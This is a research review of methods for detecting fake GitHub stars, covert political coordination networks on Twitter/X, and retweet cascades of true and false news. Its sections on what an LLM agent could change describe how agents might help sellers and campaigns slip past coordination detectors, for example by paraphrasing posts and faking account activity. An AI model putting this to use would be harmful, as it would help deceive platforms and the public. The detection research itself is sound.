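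He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024), in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, searched all 326 million stars that users gave between July 2019 and December 2024. Their tool, StarScout, looks for two patterns:

- **Throwaway accounts:** an account stars one repository and does almost nothing else, and the repository has at least 50 such stars.
- **Lockstep:** at least 50 accounts and 10 repositories form a group in which every repository received stars from at least 25 of the accounts within 30 days. StarScout finds these groups with CopyCatch.

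StarScout flagged 6.0 million stars, 4.93 million of them for lockstep behavior. Fake accounts also star popular repositories that never paid for it, apparently as camouflage, so the researchers kept only repositories where fake stars made up more than half of the stars in at least one month and more than 10% of all stars. That left 3.81 million stars, 301,000 accounts and 18,617 repositories. At the peak in July 2024, about one in six repositories that gained 50 or more stars that month had a fake-star campaign.

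The researchers estimated recall using a malware campaign that others had already exposed. StarScout found 688 of the campaign's 847 repositories (81%) and 76% of its accounts. Precision was harder to measure because nobody outside the fake-star trade knows which stars are fake, so the researchers checked how many flagged repositories and accounts had disappeared from GitHub by January 2025.

| Flagged by | Repositories gone | Accounts gone |
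| --- | --- | --- |
| Throwaway accounts | 79% | 72% |
| Lockstep | 91% | 49% |
| Either pattern | 90% | 57% |
| Random comparison | 5% | 4% |

Most of the deleted repositories had names advertising pirated software, cryptocurrency bots or game cheats, and He and colleagues infer that most of them spread malware. Deletion is therefore strong evidence that the repositories were bad, but weaker evidence that StarScout identified the fake stars correctly. It also provides little evidence about the 1,783 flagged repositories that remained. Many of those were spam, but others were AI or blockchain projects, some backed by real companies.

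About half the lockstep accounts were still on GitHub. Hao He and colleagues think StarScout may have wrongly flagged many of them, or GitHub may have concentrated on removing malware and left the accounts alone. They say their evidence alone doesn't justify punishing anyone, because only GitHub can check internet addresses. They reported 130 malicious repositories to GitHub, and all of them were gone by August 2025.

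Some of the flagged accounts may belong to people. Programmers trade stars in chat groups, and at least one company has offered gifts for them. He and colleagues count these stars as fake too, because they don't measure whether anyone likes the software. Lockstep shows that accounts act together, but not whether software runs them. A teacher who asked a class of 60 to star the same ten repositories in one month would produce the same pattern.

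Buyers of fake stars seem to get little for their money. In He and colleagues' statistical model, 1% more fake stars was associated with 0.07% more genuine stars the next month, compared with 0.36% for 1% more genuine stars. From the third month on, the association with fake stars was slightly negative. *Social Proof is in the Pudding* (2026) tested the effect directly by adding stars to repositories, and found no impact on downloads. However, it deliberately added too few stars to put a repository on GitHub's list of trending projects, where a large purchase might pay off.

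### The trade in stars in 2026

Fake stars have remained common since the study's data ended. InsiderLLM's *Fake 'Local AI' Repos on GitHub Trending* reports that nine new accounts published fake installers for popular AI tools within two hours on 30 November 2026. Bought stars had put such repositories on GitHub's lists of popular projects. They had hundreds of stars but no watchers (users who ask for notifications about a project), so simply comparing the two counts would have been enough to expose them.

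Fake stars may also influence AI assistants. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ на службе хакеров* ("AI in the service of hackers"), reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude suggested repositories from a malware campaign that used real people's names and fake stars. Neely (2026), in *Manufactured credibility meets AI-assisted discovery (Island)*, describes a similar case with 88 repositories, one of which ChatGPT recommended. Island, the security firm that investigated, could not tell whether the stars contributed to the recommendation, because the operators had also faked the projects' development histories.

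Well-known AI projects have suspicious patterns too. *Adoption and Ecosystem Health* (2026) examined software for building teams of AI agents and flagged stars that met at least two of three criteria: a new account, an empty profile, and an hour with 50 or more stars. For one of these projects, Langflow, most of the flagged stars came from accounts created the same day. This is weaker evidence than lockstep, because someone who joins GitHub to star a project they just read about would also have a new account and an empty profile.

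### What an LLM agent could change

Fluent writing doesn't help an LLM agent disguise coordinated likes and stars, just as it doesn't help disguise their timing. If a customer buys 1,000 stars, an agent running the seller's accounts still has to deliver them by the promised date. Spreading them out would make the customer wait longer.

CopyCatch's illustrative settings allow a rough estimate of the cost of spreading out. If a seller reuses 1,000 accounts for 100 orders of 1,000 likes, each account serves 100 customers. If each account may serve only four, the seller needs 25,000 accounts, and the cost of accounts per like rises 25-fold. Keeping the same accounts and waiting instead would take about a year per order. Some sellers have accepted slower delivery. He and colleagues cite research on Facebook "like farms" that escaped detectors of this kind by imitating realistic activity and avoiding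 bursts. Among the seven star sellers, the most expensive was also the slowest, at 7 to 30 days, but this is only one seller, and its accounts may also have been better.

LLM agents matter more because they could make convincing accounts cheaper. In He and colleagues' data, 78% of the accounts in fake-star campaigns did almost nothing but give stars, while 15% also published code and created repositories. An agent could cheaply add that kind of activity to every account, which would defeat StarScout's test for throwaway accounts and make manual inspection much harder. If agents also made accounts cheaper to register and maintain, sellers could use each one for fewer customers, and fewer groups would reach the thresholds for detecting lockstep behavior.

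However, an agent cannot make a new account old. In the Chinese newsletter *「一顆 GitHub star 的批發價格是 0.06 美元」窥探千萬美金的 「star 黑市」*, redsillicon reports that sellers on Telegram ask $5,000 for a GitHub account with five years of history. At $0.10 a star, such an account would have to star 50,000 repositories to earn back its price. A platform that gave more weight to stars from older accounts would therefore make bulk orders much more expensive, but it would also give less weight to stars from genuine newcomers.

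## Coordination networks in political campaigns on Twitter and X

A seller of likes or stars has to send many accounts to the same few targets, but accounts in a covert political campaign can post anything that might persuade people. Paid staff often write the posts, so these accounts can pass every test for automation. Researchers therefore look for groups of accounts whose actions are more alike than chance would explain. They usually have to rely on the platform to identify which accounts belonged to a campaign, but a court published a list of the accounts in one that South Korea's secret service ran in 2012.

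### The South Korean secret service on Twitter

Before South Korea's presidential election of December 2012, agents of the National Intelligence Service posed on Twitter as ordinary supporters of the conservative candidate, Park Geun-hye. Less than ten days before the vote, an opposition politician found one of the agents in an office that the service used for the campaign. The agent locked herself in for more than 40 hours and deleted files, but prosecutors still found account names and passwords in e-mails on her two computers. The court records list 1,008 account names. This list is better evidence than most labels in the field because it doesn't depend on how the accounts behaved.

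Keller, Schoch and colleagues (2019), in *Political Astroturfing on Twitter*, found 702 of these accounts in a 10% sample of tweets from June to December 2012. They expected the accounts to resemble one another because of a principal-agent problem. The organiser (the principal) wants to change public opinion, while the hired participants (the agents) want to be paid for as little work as possible. An organiser can easily count tweets but needs much longer to judge whether an account is believable, so an agent can meet the target by pasting one message into twenty accounts. The court records fit this explanation. The South Korean agents reported their numbers of tweets and new followers to a chief officer, and apparently nobody rewarded them for creating convincing personas.

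The accounts tweeted mostly during office hours and less at weekends, when ordinary users were most active. They also posted the same texts, and only slightly more than half of the roughly 100,000 original campaign tweets in the sample were unique. More than 85% of the copies appeared within a minute of each other. Keller and colleagues call this co-tweeting. Co-retweeting, in which two accounts repost the same tweet, was even more common, but only 20% of it happened within a minute. It is also weaker evidence of coordination, since two strangers who follow the same politician may both retweet her as soon as she posts.

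To look for accounts the court had missed, the researchers linked all accounts in the sample that had repeatedly co-tweeted within a minute. The largest connected group had 730 accounts, and only 68 of them were on the court's list. The other 662 became suspects. Similar searches based on retweets brought the total to 834 (the paper's introduction gives 921).

This evidence rests only on the accounts' association with other accounts, so Keller and colleagues checked what had happened to the suspected accounts. The secret service had shut down its accounts after the discovery.

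| Accounts | Still active | Deactivated by their owners | Suspended by Twitter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random users | 40.1% | 37.5% | 3.5% |
| On the court's list | 0.5% | 96.5% | 2.0% |
| Suspects from co-tweeting | 7.7% | 64.5% | 17.9% |
| Suspects from co-retweeting | 7.9% | 72.9% | 6.8% |

Most of the suspected accounts disappeared in the same way as the known ones, which is good evidence that many belonged to the campaign. But Twitter had suspended 17.9% of the co-tweeting suspects, about nine times the rate for accounts on the court's list, so some of them were probably ordinary spam bots.

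The campaign seems to have achieved little on Twitter. Its known and suspected accounts wrote just over 1% of the original tweets in the sample, and about 40% of the retweets that the known accounts received came from other known accounts. This result may not hold for other campaigns. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) also found limited influence in British data, but it estimated that the accounts in several other campaigns were at least as well placed to spread messages as the most central users.

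### The same test in other countries

Schoch, Keller and colleagues (2022), in *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world*, applied the method to 33 campaigns with at least 50,000 tweets each, nearly all from lists that Twitter had published. They counted an account as detected if it had co-tweeted with another account in the campaign within a minute, or had co-retweeted with one at least ten times. These criteria detected, on average, 74% of a campaign's accounts.

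To measure false positives, the researchers drew samples of ordinary users for six of the cases. They matched these users to the campaign's accounts by country and number of tweets, and for a harder test they chose users who had also tweeted the campaign's hashtags. For the Russian Internet Research Agency's campaign in the United States, the method detected more than 80% of the campaign's accounts and wrongly flagged about 1% of the ordinary users. If 1% of all accounts belonged to the campaign, about 45% of flagged accounts would be part of it.

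The false-positive rate would probably be higher on a whole platform than in a random sample. A campaign's list includes all of its known accounts, while a random sample splits up groups of friends and fellow activists. If someone regularly retweets the same posts as five friends, a sample of one in every 100 users has only about a 5% chance of including any of the five, so this person would almost always look independent.

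Twitter may also have used similar methods to find the campaigns, which would inflate the detection rate. Schoch and colleagues concede this and point to the South Korean case, where the labels came from the agents' own computers.

### How to build a coordination network

Identical tweets are only one sign of coordination. Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, set out a general method that works with almost any behaviour accounts can share:

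1. Choose a trace, meaning a kind of behaviour that independent people rarely have in common, such as retweeting the same posts or using the same hashtags in the same order. Leave out accounts with too little activity to judge.
2. Link each account to the items it shared.
3. Give rare items more weight than popular ones.
4. Compute how similar each pair of accounts is, and link the two accounts with that strength.
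5. Cut the weak links, for example all but the strongest 0.5%.
6. Find the groups of accounts that are still connected, and inspect them by hand.

For the third step, Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, multiply the number of times an account used an item by

ln(1 + N / n)

where N is the number of accounts and n is the number that used the item. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine. It multiplies the two accounts' weights for each item they share, adds up the products and divides the sum by the lengths of the two lists of weights, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. The result is 0 if the accounts share nothing and 1 if they share the same items in the same proportions.

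Suppose two accounts in a network of 1,000 have both retweeted a popular post, which 500 accounts retweeted, and an obscure post, which five accounts retweeted. The popular post has a weight of ln(3), or 1.10, and the obscure post has a weight of ln(201), or 5.30.

| What the two accounts have in common | Similarity without weights | Similarity with weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the popular post | 0.50 | 0.04 |
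| Only the obscure post | 0.50 | 0.96 |

Pacheco and colleagues tried the method on five sets of Twitter data. Among accounts that tweeted about the White Helmets, a rescue organisation in the Syrian civil war, they found one group that retweeted attacks on the organisation and another that retweeted its defenders. Using images tweeted about the Hong Kong protests, they found three groups with 315 accounts, again from both sides of the dispute.

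On one day before the 2018 midterm elections in the United States, the largest group of accounts with identical hashtag sequences had 404 members. They had posted through an app called Backfire Trump, which tweeted at the president whenever somebody died from gun violence. Software wrote these posts and the accounts acted together, but their owners may well have been sincere supporters of gun control who had let the app post for them. The method cannot determine whether the owners were sincere, and its designers don't claim that it can.

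### Combining several traces

*Unmasking the Web of Deceit* (Luceri, Pantè and colleagues, 2023) tested such networks on 49 million tweets from campaigns that Twitter had attributed to six countries or pairs of countries, along with tweets by ordinary users on the same topics. With cutoffs from earlier research, the five traces tested had average AUCs between 0.47 and 0.61, close to guessing. Choosing the best cutoff for each trace raised this to between 0.52 and 0.72.

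One reason is that campaigns differ in what they do. The table gives the share of each country's campaign accounts that appeared in each network.

| Campaign | Same retweets | Same links | Same hashtag sequences | Similar text | Fast retweets | Any of the five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cuba | 94% | 44% | 82% | 73% | 71% | 97% |
| Russia | 59% | 94% | 60% | 90% | 34% | 97% |
| Venezuela | 85% | 91% | 38% | 77% | 61% | 96% |
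| Egypt and UAE | 76% | 89% | 70% | 81% | 11% | 96% |
| Iran | 62% | 61% | 25% | 64% | 22% | 87% |
| China | 58% | 77% | 17% | 32% | 12% | 84% |

Luceri and colleagues therefore merged the networks, linking two accounts if any of the five traces linked them. They also ranked accounts by eigenvector centrality, which is high for accounts with links to many other well-linked accounts, instead of by their strongest link. This counts weak similarities to many accounts as evidence, as well as strong similarity to one. With both changes, the average AUC was 0.83. A classifier trained on labelled accounts in the merged network reached 0.94.

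These scores may be too high because the data contain far more tweets per campaign account than per ordinary account. Luceri and colleagues had the full history of every campaign account but at most 100 tweets from each ordinary user. The China data have about 2,700 tweets per campaign account and 46 per ordinary user. An account with 2,700 tweets has many more chances to have something in common with other accounts, so it will have more links to them even if it coordinates with nobody.

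### How much overlap chance predicts

Whether an overlap is suspicious depends on how large an overlap chance would produce. Suppose two accounts each share 50 posts out of 10,000, and all the posts are equally popular. Any post that the first account shared has a 50 in 10,000 chance of being among the second account's posts, so the expected overlap is

50 × 50 / 10,000 = 0.25 posts

If the two accounts have 10 posts in common, that is 40 times the expected number. The probability of an overlap of 10 or more is about 3 in 100 trillion. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, and an overlap this large would probably not occur by chance in any of them.

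Popular posts spoil this calculation. Suppose 50 of the 10,000 posts are hits, and each account takes half of its 50 posts from the hits and half from the rest. The expected overlap is now

25 × 25 / 50 + 25 × 25 / 9,950 ≈ 12.6 posts

An overlap of 10, which was nearly impossible before, is now slightly less than chance predicts. Very active accounts also raise the expected overlap. If all posts are equally popular but each account shares 500 of them, the expected overlap is 25.

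A fixed cutoff ignores both effects. Weighting rare items more heavily reduces the first but doesn't correct for activity. Keeping only the strongest 0.5% of links has a further drawback, because some links always remain, even in data without any coordination.

### The null model of October 2026

Pacheco and colleagues had suggested in 2020 that a null model could replace fixed cutoffs, and Silva and colleagues published one in October 2026. In principle, it works by shuffling. The data are a long list in which each row pairs an account with an item it shared. Shuffling the items while leaving the accounts in place gives a random dataset in which every account is as active as before and every item as popular, but nobody coordinates. (Full shuffling was too slow, so the researchers approximated it by drawing items at random in proportion to their popularity.)

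They then compared each pair's real similarity with 100,000 simulated values for two accounts with the same levels of activity. If β of the simulated values are at least as high as the real one, the pair's p-value is

p = (1 + β) / (1 + 100,000)

A small p-value means that chance would rarely make two such accounts so similar. In data on a Cuban campaign, two pairs of accounts both had a hashtag similarity of about 0.74. For the less active pair, p was below 0.01. For the more active pair, it was above 0.9, so chance would usually have made those two accounts even more alike. The similarity typically expected by chance rose from about 0.2 for accounts that used ten hashtags to more than 0.9 for accounts that used 500.

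Silva and colleagues calculated p-values for the retweets, hashtags and links that each pair of accounts shared, then multiplied them. A pair of accounts with p-values of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 gets a score of 0.001. This exaggerates the evidence, since three unrelated tests would give a product that small by chance about 3% of the time, but the researchers use the scores only to rank accounts. The best of their eight variants also multiplied each account's scores across all the accounts it shared anything with. Each extra partner can only lower that product, so this step may bring back some of the bias against active accounts that the null model removes.

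The test covered nine campaigns from six state actors, with about 19 million posts and 152,000 accounts. The table shows the results of the best variant.

| Campaign | Campaign accounts with enough data | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Venezuela 1 | 475 of 578 | 1.00 |
| Cuba | 428 of 503 | 0.97 |
| Ecuador | 227 of 786 | 0.93 |
| UAE | 2,822 of 3,658 | 0.88 |
| Iran 3 | 173 of 210 | 0.76 |
| China 1 | 124 of 699 | 0.67 |
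| Iran 4 | 227 of 2,519 | 0.63 |
| Iran 1 | 313 of 660 | 0.60 |
| Iran 6 | 148 of 209 | 0.34 |

The mean is about 0.75, but scores range from perfect to worse than guessing. In the Iran 6 data, genuine users tended to look more suspicious than the campaign accounts. This may be because the null model does not account for topics. The researchers had picked the genuine users because they discussed related subjects, and people who care about the same subject share the same posts without coordinating. A campaign's own activity can also make its posts popular, which makes sharing them look less unusual.

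The method could not score about half of the campaign accounts, because they hadn't shared enough items. Silva and colleagues did not run older methods on the same data, so it is unknown whether the null model detects campaigns better than a well-chosen cutoff. Its clearest advantage is that analysts can use it to explain why one pair of accounts is suspicious and another, equally similar pair is not.

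A comparison group of ordinary users can help show whether apparent interaction between campaigns is unusual. An earlier study had reported strategic interaction between the covert campaigns of thirteen states. *Beyond Interaction Patterns* (Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues, 2025) compared such campaigns with ordinary users who discussed the same topics at the same time. The campaigns of Egypt and the UAE seemed connected to Qatar's, for example, but their accounts did not retweet one another significantly more than the ordinary users did (p = 0.49). Retweeting between the other pairs of states was not significantly higher either.

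### The Israel-Hamas war on X

In *Israel-Hamas War on X*, Elmas, Silva and colleagues (2026) studied 4.5 million tweets by 1.5 million accounts, nearly all from the first ten weeks of the war in 2023. They looked for accounts that retweeted the same users, used the same words or shared the same hashtags, links or images. With a fixed cutoff that kept only the strongest 0.001% of connections between accounts, they found 11 groups totaling 541 accounts.

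The groups coordinated in simple ways, some by repeatedly retweeting the same few accounts and others by pasting the same text. No links between accounts based on hashtags, web addresses or images remained after the cutoff, and no two accounts coordinated in more than one way. The largest group mainly retweeted two accounts associated with Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Another group pasted a call for a ceasefire from a Quaker lobbying organisation in the United States, and a third asked for Starlink internet access for Gaza.

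Such a strict cutoff keeps accounts that paste the same sentence or retweet only two users, because they are almost perfectly similar. It would have removed the links between accounts in a more careful campaign, so the findings don't prove that all the campaigns in the war were unsophisticated.

Elmas and colleagues also checked whether the groups were spreading misleading posts. They gave the language model GPT-5.2 the 191 posts that at least five accounts in a group had retweeted, and one researcher verified the 12 it classified as misleading. All 12 came from three groups. One post falsely reported that a woman abducted by Hamas was alive in a Gaza hospital. Five presented footage of a 2013 student protest in Egypt as proof that Al Jazeera had staged scenes of dead bodies in Gaza. The true number may be higher, because nobody checked the posts that the model had not classified as misleading,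 and the count left out text that accounts had pasted rather than retweeted.

Most of the other groups seemed to be engaged in advocacy, religious solidarity or humanitarian appeals. The researchers simulated removing the 30 accounts that had retweeted the 191 posts most often, but coordinated accounts still retweeted all 12 misleading posts. When they instead removed the nine accounts that had spread the largest number of misleading posts, five of the 12 lost all their coordinated support. Choosing accounts this way requires knowing which posts are misleading as well as which accounts coordinate.

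### Activists and fans who coordinate

Fans and activists coordinate too, often more openly and enthusiastically than paid staff. *Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election* (2020) describes activists as typically coordinated but authentic. *The Spread of Propaganda by Coordinated Communities on Social Media* (2021) found that an extremely coordinated community in that election consisted of protesting activists, whom a detector would have flagged if it treated coordination as proof of manipulation.

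Keller, Schoch and their colleagues argue that timing distinguishes activists from paid participants. Activists copy and adapt what their friends post, so a message spreads over hours or days and its wording varies, whereas paid participants respond to the same instruction at once. Schoch and colleagues tested this on a German campaign in which people encouraged others to get a COVID-19 vaccine. Its participants co-tweeted and co-retweeted about as rarely as random users.

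That is encouraging, but it was only one campaign, and its participants wrote personal messages. The Quaker appeal is harder because all the accounts posted identical text. Elmas and colleagues suspect that a network of retweet bots may have been involved, since almost none of these accounts wrote any other original tweet in the data. But supporters who pasted a ready-made message and otherwise only retweeted would leave the same record. A test based on timing would also misclassify fans who agree to post a slogan at eight o'clock as bots.

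*The Spread of Propaganda by Coordinated Communities on Social Media* recommends combining coordination with signs of harmful intent in the content, such as propaganda techniques. In the data on the Israel-Hamas war, however, neither toxic language nor a fearful tone predicted which groups spread misleading posts. For example, the group behind the Al Jazeera claim retweeted a fact-checking organisation in neutral language. *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis* (2020) reports that a trained classifier performed worse when the test included legitimate communities or campaigns of a kind it had not seen.

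Malkamäki and colleagues propose asking whether a campaign discloses who is behind it. This test gives sensible answers in clear cases, such as the Quaker organisation that promoted its appeal under its own name and the South Korean agents who hid their employer. The researchers add that secrecy alone doesn't prove deception, since people under authoritarian governments may have to conceal their names without necessarily pretending to be somebody else.

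A coordination network doesn't show who pays or instructs an account. In South Korea that information came from e-mails, and outside researchers rarely have anything similar. The network can help them choose which accounts to investigate together, but it is a poor basis for accusing anyone.

### The cost of hiding coordination

Keller and colleagues list the drawbacks for a campaign of hiding its coordination. If accounts post at different times, fewer messages appear while they matter. Unrelated posts make the accounts look more natural but make the campaign's message harder to notice, and rewording each post takes staff time.

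Language models have made it very easy to reword posts, which could make co-tweeting, the clearest sign of coordination in the South Korean case, harder to detect. Pacheco and colleagues anticipated this in 2020, when the available model was GPT-2. They chose to compare sequences of hashtags partly because paraphrased posts would probably still carry the same hashtags.

LLM agents also weaken the principal-agent explanation. A paid employee who maintains a hundred personas will probably make them alike to save effort, but a program has no such reason to do so. A campaign still needs many accounts to promote the same people, links or claims during an election or a war, and researchers can use a null model to test for this common purpose without reading the text. As with bought likes, an operator who has each account do less needs more accounts.

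## The shape of retweet cascades of true and false news

A coordination network shows that two accounts retweeted the same post, but not whether one got it from the other. Researchers who try to trace how a post passed from account to account obtain a cascade, the tree of reposts of one original post. They have mostly used cascades to study whether false news spreads differently from true news. The answer depended on how they compared the cascades, and detecting bots from cascades would involve the same difficulty.

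### Measuring a cascade

A cascade's size is the number of accounts in it. Its depth is the number of steps in the longest chain of reposts, and its maximum breadth is the largest number of accounts at any one depth. If Ana posts something and Ben, Cara, Dan and Eve all repost it directly from her, the cascade is a star with a depth of 1 and a maximum breadth of 4. If Ben reposts it from Ana, Cara from Ben, Dan from Cara and Eve from Dan, the cascade is a chain with a depth of 4 and a maximum breadth of 1.

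Depth can mislead, as Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016) point out in *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*. A huge broadcast with one long side branch is deep, even though nearly everyone got the post from the same source. They proposed structural virality instead, which is the average distance between all pairs of accounts in the tree:

ν = Σᵢ Σⱼ dᵢⱼ / (n(n − 1))

Here n is the number of accounts and dᵢⱼ is the number of steps between accounts i and j, in either direction. Five accounts form ten pairs. In the star, four pairs are one step apart and six are two steps apart, so the average is 16/10, or 1.6. In the chain, four pairs are one step apart, three are two steps apart, two are three steps apart and one is four steps apart, so the average is 20/10, or 2.0.

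| Who reposts from whom | Depth | Maximum breadth | Structural virality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All four from Ana (star) | 1 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Ben, Cara and Dan from Ana, Eve from Dan | 2 | 3 | 1.8 |
| Ben and Cara from Ana, Dan from Ben, Eve from Cara | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Each from the person before (chain) | 4 | 1 | 2.0 |

The last two rows have the same score because the formula ignores which account posted first, a weakness that *Go viral or go broadcast?* (2020) criticises. The gap between the lowest and highest possible scores grows with the number of accounts. With 100 accounts, a star scores 1.98 and a chain scores 33.7.

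Goel and colleagues applied the measure to about 1.2 billion posts of web links on Twitter from 2011 and 2012. The average cascade had 1.3 accounts, and only about one in 4,000 reached 100, so most cascades were too small to have an informative shape. Larger cascades of the same size ranged from almost pure stars to deep trees. For images and videos, the median structural virality stayed below 3 even in cascades of 10,000 reposts or more, while for petitions it was between 7 and 8.

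### True and false news on Twitter

*The Spread of True and False News Online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) is the best-known study of cascades. It covered about 126,000 cascades from 2006 to 2017, in which about 3 million people tweeted stories that six fact-checking organisations had investigated. The organisations agreed on 95–98% of their verdicts.

False stories spread farther, faster, deeper and more broadly than true ones. True stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false cascades routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True stories also took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people. The accounts that spread false stories had fewer followers and were less active, so their popularity doesn't explain the wider spread. After adjusting for such differences, false stories were 70% more likely to be retweeted.

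Fact-checkers may choose unusual stories, so three students independently checked a second sample of 13,240 cascades that no fact-checker had covered. The results were nearly identical to those from the first sample.

Vosoughi and colleagues also tested whether bots explained the difference between true and false news. They ran the analysis without the accounts a bot detector had flagged, then again with them. Bots sped up true and false news by about the same amount, and false news still spread farther, faster, deeper and more broadly. The conclusions also held when they left out every cascade started by a bot, and when they used a second detector. They attributed the difference more to people than to bots.

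The main detector was BotOrNot, later renamed Botometer, which often mistook people for bots. Removing accounts at random would also have preserved the differences between true and false news. The test therefore shows the differences did not depend on the flagged accounts, but is weaker evidence about what bots did.

### Comparing cascades of equal size

A cascade that reaches more people usually has to be deeper, broader or both. Suppose small cascades always have a depth of 2 and large ones a depth of 6, whether the story is true or false. If 10% of true stories and 30% of false ones produce large cascades, the average depth is 2.4 for true stories and 3.2 for false ones. The averages differ only because more of the false stories produce large cascades, so the difference disappears when we compare cascades of the same size.

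Juul and Ugander (2021) made this comparison with the Twitter data in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*. When they drew subsamples in which the true and false cascades had the same sizes, the differences in shape largely vanished. Stanford News' *The best way to counter fake news is to limit person-to-person spread* (2021) gives the example of a true story and a false story that each reached 100 people and could not be told apart by their cascade patterns. False stories did produce larger cascades, because people were more likely to pass them on.

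A simple model of contagion explains why this can happen. Suppose the next event in a cascade is either a new repost, with probability q, or an account losing interest, with probability 1 − q. A cascade of four accounts takes three reposts and ends when all four accounts have lost interest. Whatever its shape, its probability therefore contains the same factor:

q³ × (1 − q)⁴

A more infectious story has a higher q and produces large cascades more often. But q does not affect which account someone reposts from, so the proportions of stars and chains among four-account cascades stay the same. Juul says in *What does who-infected-who tell us about contagion?* that this applies to any measure of a tree's shape. The result assumes an unlimited population in which anyone can pass the story to anyone else, which only roughly describes Twitter.

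*Emotions explain differences in the diffusion of true vs. false social media rumors* (2021) suggests that a better understanding of how false content spreads could provide features for automatic classifiers. If the cascades differ in size, such a classifier could score well just by learning that false stories are more popular. It would then be little help in comparing two equally popular stories or judging a new story whose cascade is still small.

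A bot detector based on shape also needs to compare cascades of equal size, because a post with 500 bought retweets has a bigger cascade than a similar post without them. But Juul and Ugander found that petitions, news, images and videos still differed in shape at equal sizes, presumably because people share them in different ways. Bought retweets might differ too, since the accounts repost because a customer paid, not because someone they follow reposted. If they all repost directly from the customer, however, the cascade is a star, and the most popular images and videos on Twitter had cascades close to that shape.

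### Guessing who reposted from whom

The trees in these studies are partly guesswork, because data from Twitter, X, Bluesky, Threads and Mastodon link every retweet to the author of the original post. If Eve retweets Ana's post after seeing Dan's retweet of it, the record links Eve to Ana rather than Dan, so every cascade in the raw data is a star.

Researchers usually infer the tree from follower links and timestamps. Suppose Ana posts at 9:00, Ben reposts at 9:05 and Cara, who follows Ben, reposts at 9:10. Dan follows all three and reposts at 9:12. The usual rule links him to Cara, the most recent reposter he follows, which gives the cascade a depth of 3. If he had seen Ben's repost or Ana's original, the depth would be 2.

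Goel and colleagues reported identifying the right source in about 95% of instances, partly because many users named their source in the tweet. That was in 2011 and 2012, before Twitter made its algorithmic feed the default. DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues (2024), in *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics*, point out that about half the posts in X's "For you" feed come from accounts the user does not follow. When a user reposts one of these posts, a rule based on follower links cannot identify the source.

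To see how much the rule matters, DeVerna and colleagues rebuilt 28,062 of the true and false news cascades with another method, which picks each account's source at random but favours accounts with many followers and accounts that reposted recently. They built 100 versions of each cascade under each of nine settings. In cascades of more than about 100 accounts, a new version and the original tree shared fewer than 20% of their combined links. Versions built with the same setting differed about as much from one another.

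They also compared depth, breadth and structural virality across all ten ways of building the trees, and found significant differences in 122 of the 135 comparisons. With this many cascades even small differences are significant, so the low overlap in links is more worrying. The low overlap does not show that the original trees were wrong, because the new method ignores useful evidence about who follows whom, and nobody has the true trees to check either method against. But Juul and Ugander's comparison relied on the original trees, so wrong links could have hidden a real difference in shape between true and false news.

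Researchers also have to decide where to place an account that follows none of the earlier reposters. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025), a study of posts on X, links such an account directly to the original post, while Goel and colleagues started a new cascade with it. This affects how bought retweets appear in the data, because a seller's accounts may have no follower links to the customer or to anyone else in the cascade. Linking them to the original post makes the cascade look more like a star, whereas starting new cascades leaves them out of it.

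Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to X, keeps better records of reposts. According to *Social influence aggregation on Weibo* (2026), its repost links show whose repost a user passed on. But archives that contain only these links do not label posts as true or false, so they cannot replace the Twitter data for comparing true and false news.

### Cascades as evidence of bots

Few published studies test whether the shape of a cascade can identify bots. One of the closest is *On the Influence of Twitter Trolls during the 2016 US Presidential Election* (2019), which reconstructed 88,714 cascades of 5,084 web links and then removed the troll accounts. This split some cascades and raised the total to 95,539, so a few trolls had connected people who would otherwise have been in separate cascades. The distribution of structural virality did not change, which suggests that the trolls had little effect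 on the overall pattern. However, the study did not compare cascades containing many trolls with similar ones containing none.

Giatsoglou, Chatzakou and colleagues (2015), in *Retweeting activity on Twitter*, had more success with a different graph, which showed who followed whom among the retweeters of each post. They did not try to work out who had retweeted from whom. They tracked 24 Twitter users for up to three months and collected about 6 million retweets of their posts. They had labelled 13 of the users as fraudulent because of spam links, repetitive promotions or invented profiles.

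| Measurement | Honest users | Fraudulent users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Triangles among retweeters | Few, often none | For some, nearly as many as possible |
| Retweeters who follow the author but no other retweeter | 10–90% | Below 0.1% for many |
| Retweets per retweeter | Very uneven | Nearly equal |

The pattern in the first row is the opposite of the one in e-mail, where triangles were a sign of genuine senders. Giatsoglou and colleagues think a script probably created the bots and made them follow one another. The retweeters of some other fraudulent posts had no links to one another. In these cases, Twitter later suspended more than 20% of the retweeters, compared with less than 10% for the other posts.

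The researchers measured how evenly the retweets were spread by squaring each retweeter's share of the total and adding up the squares. If four accounts have each retweeted a user five times, every share is a quarter and the sum is 0.25, the lowest possible value for four accounts. If one account made 17 of the 20 retweets and the other three made one each, the sum is 0.73. Honest users tended to have a few devoted fans, while many bots retweeted their customer about equally often.

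These are plausible signs of paid retweeting, but 24 users are too few to estimate an error rate. A fan club whose members all follow one another could also produce many triangles.

*Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* measures how much influence coordinated accounts have in a cascade, once a detector or a platform has identified them. It divides the number of ordinary accounts that reposted directly from a coordinated one by the most that the same number of coordinated accounts could have reached from any positions in the tree. Suppose Ben, Cara and Dan repost Ana's post, six people repost it from Ben, and one reposts it from Cara. A single coordinated account would reach the most people in Ben's position, with six direct reposts. If the coordinated account is Cara, its influence is 1/6, or 17% of the maximum.

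In 4,116 cascades from the 2019 British election, the figure was often about 10% for the larger cascades with many coordinated accounts. Those accounts reposted a lot, but few other people reposted from them. In trees built from several state-backed campaigns, including ones by the UAE, Cuba and Ecuador, coordinated accounts came close to the maximum. The two results are hard to compare because the second set of trees came from networks that combined many posts and did not show how any single post spread.

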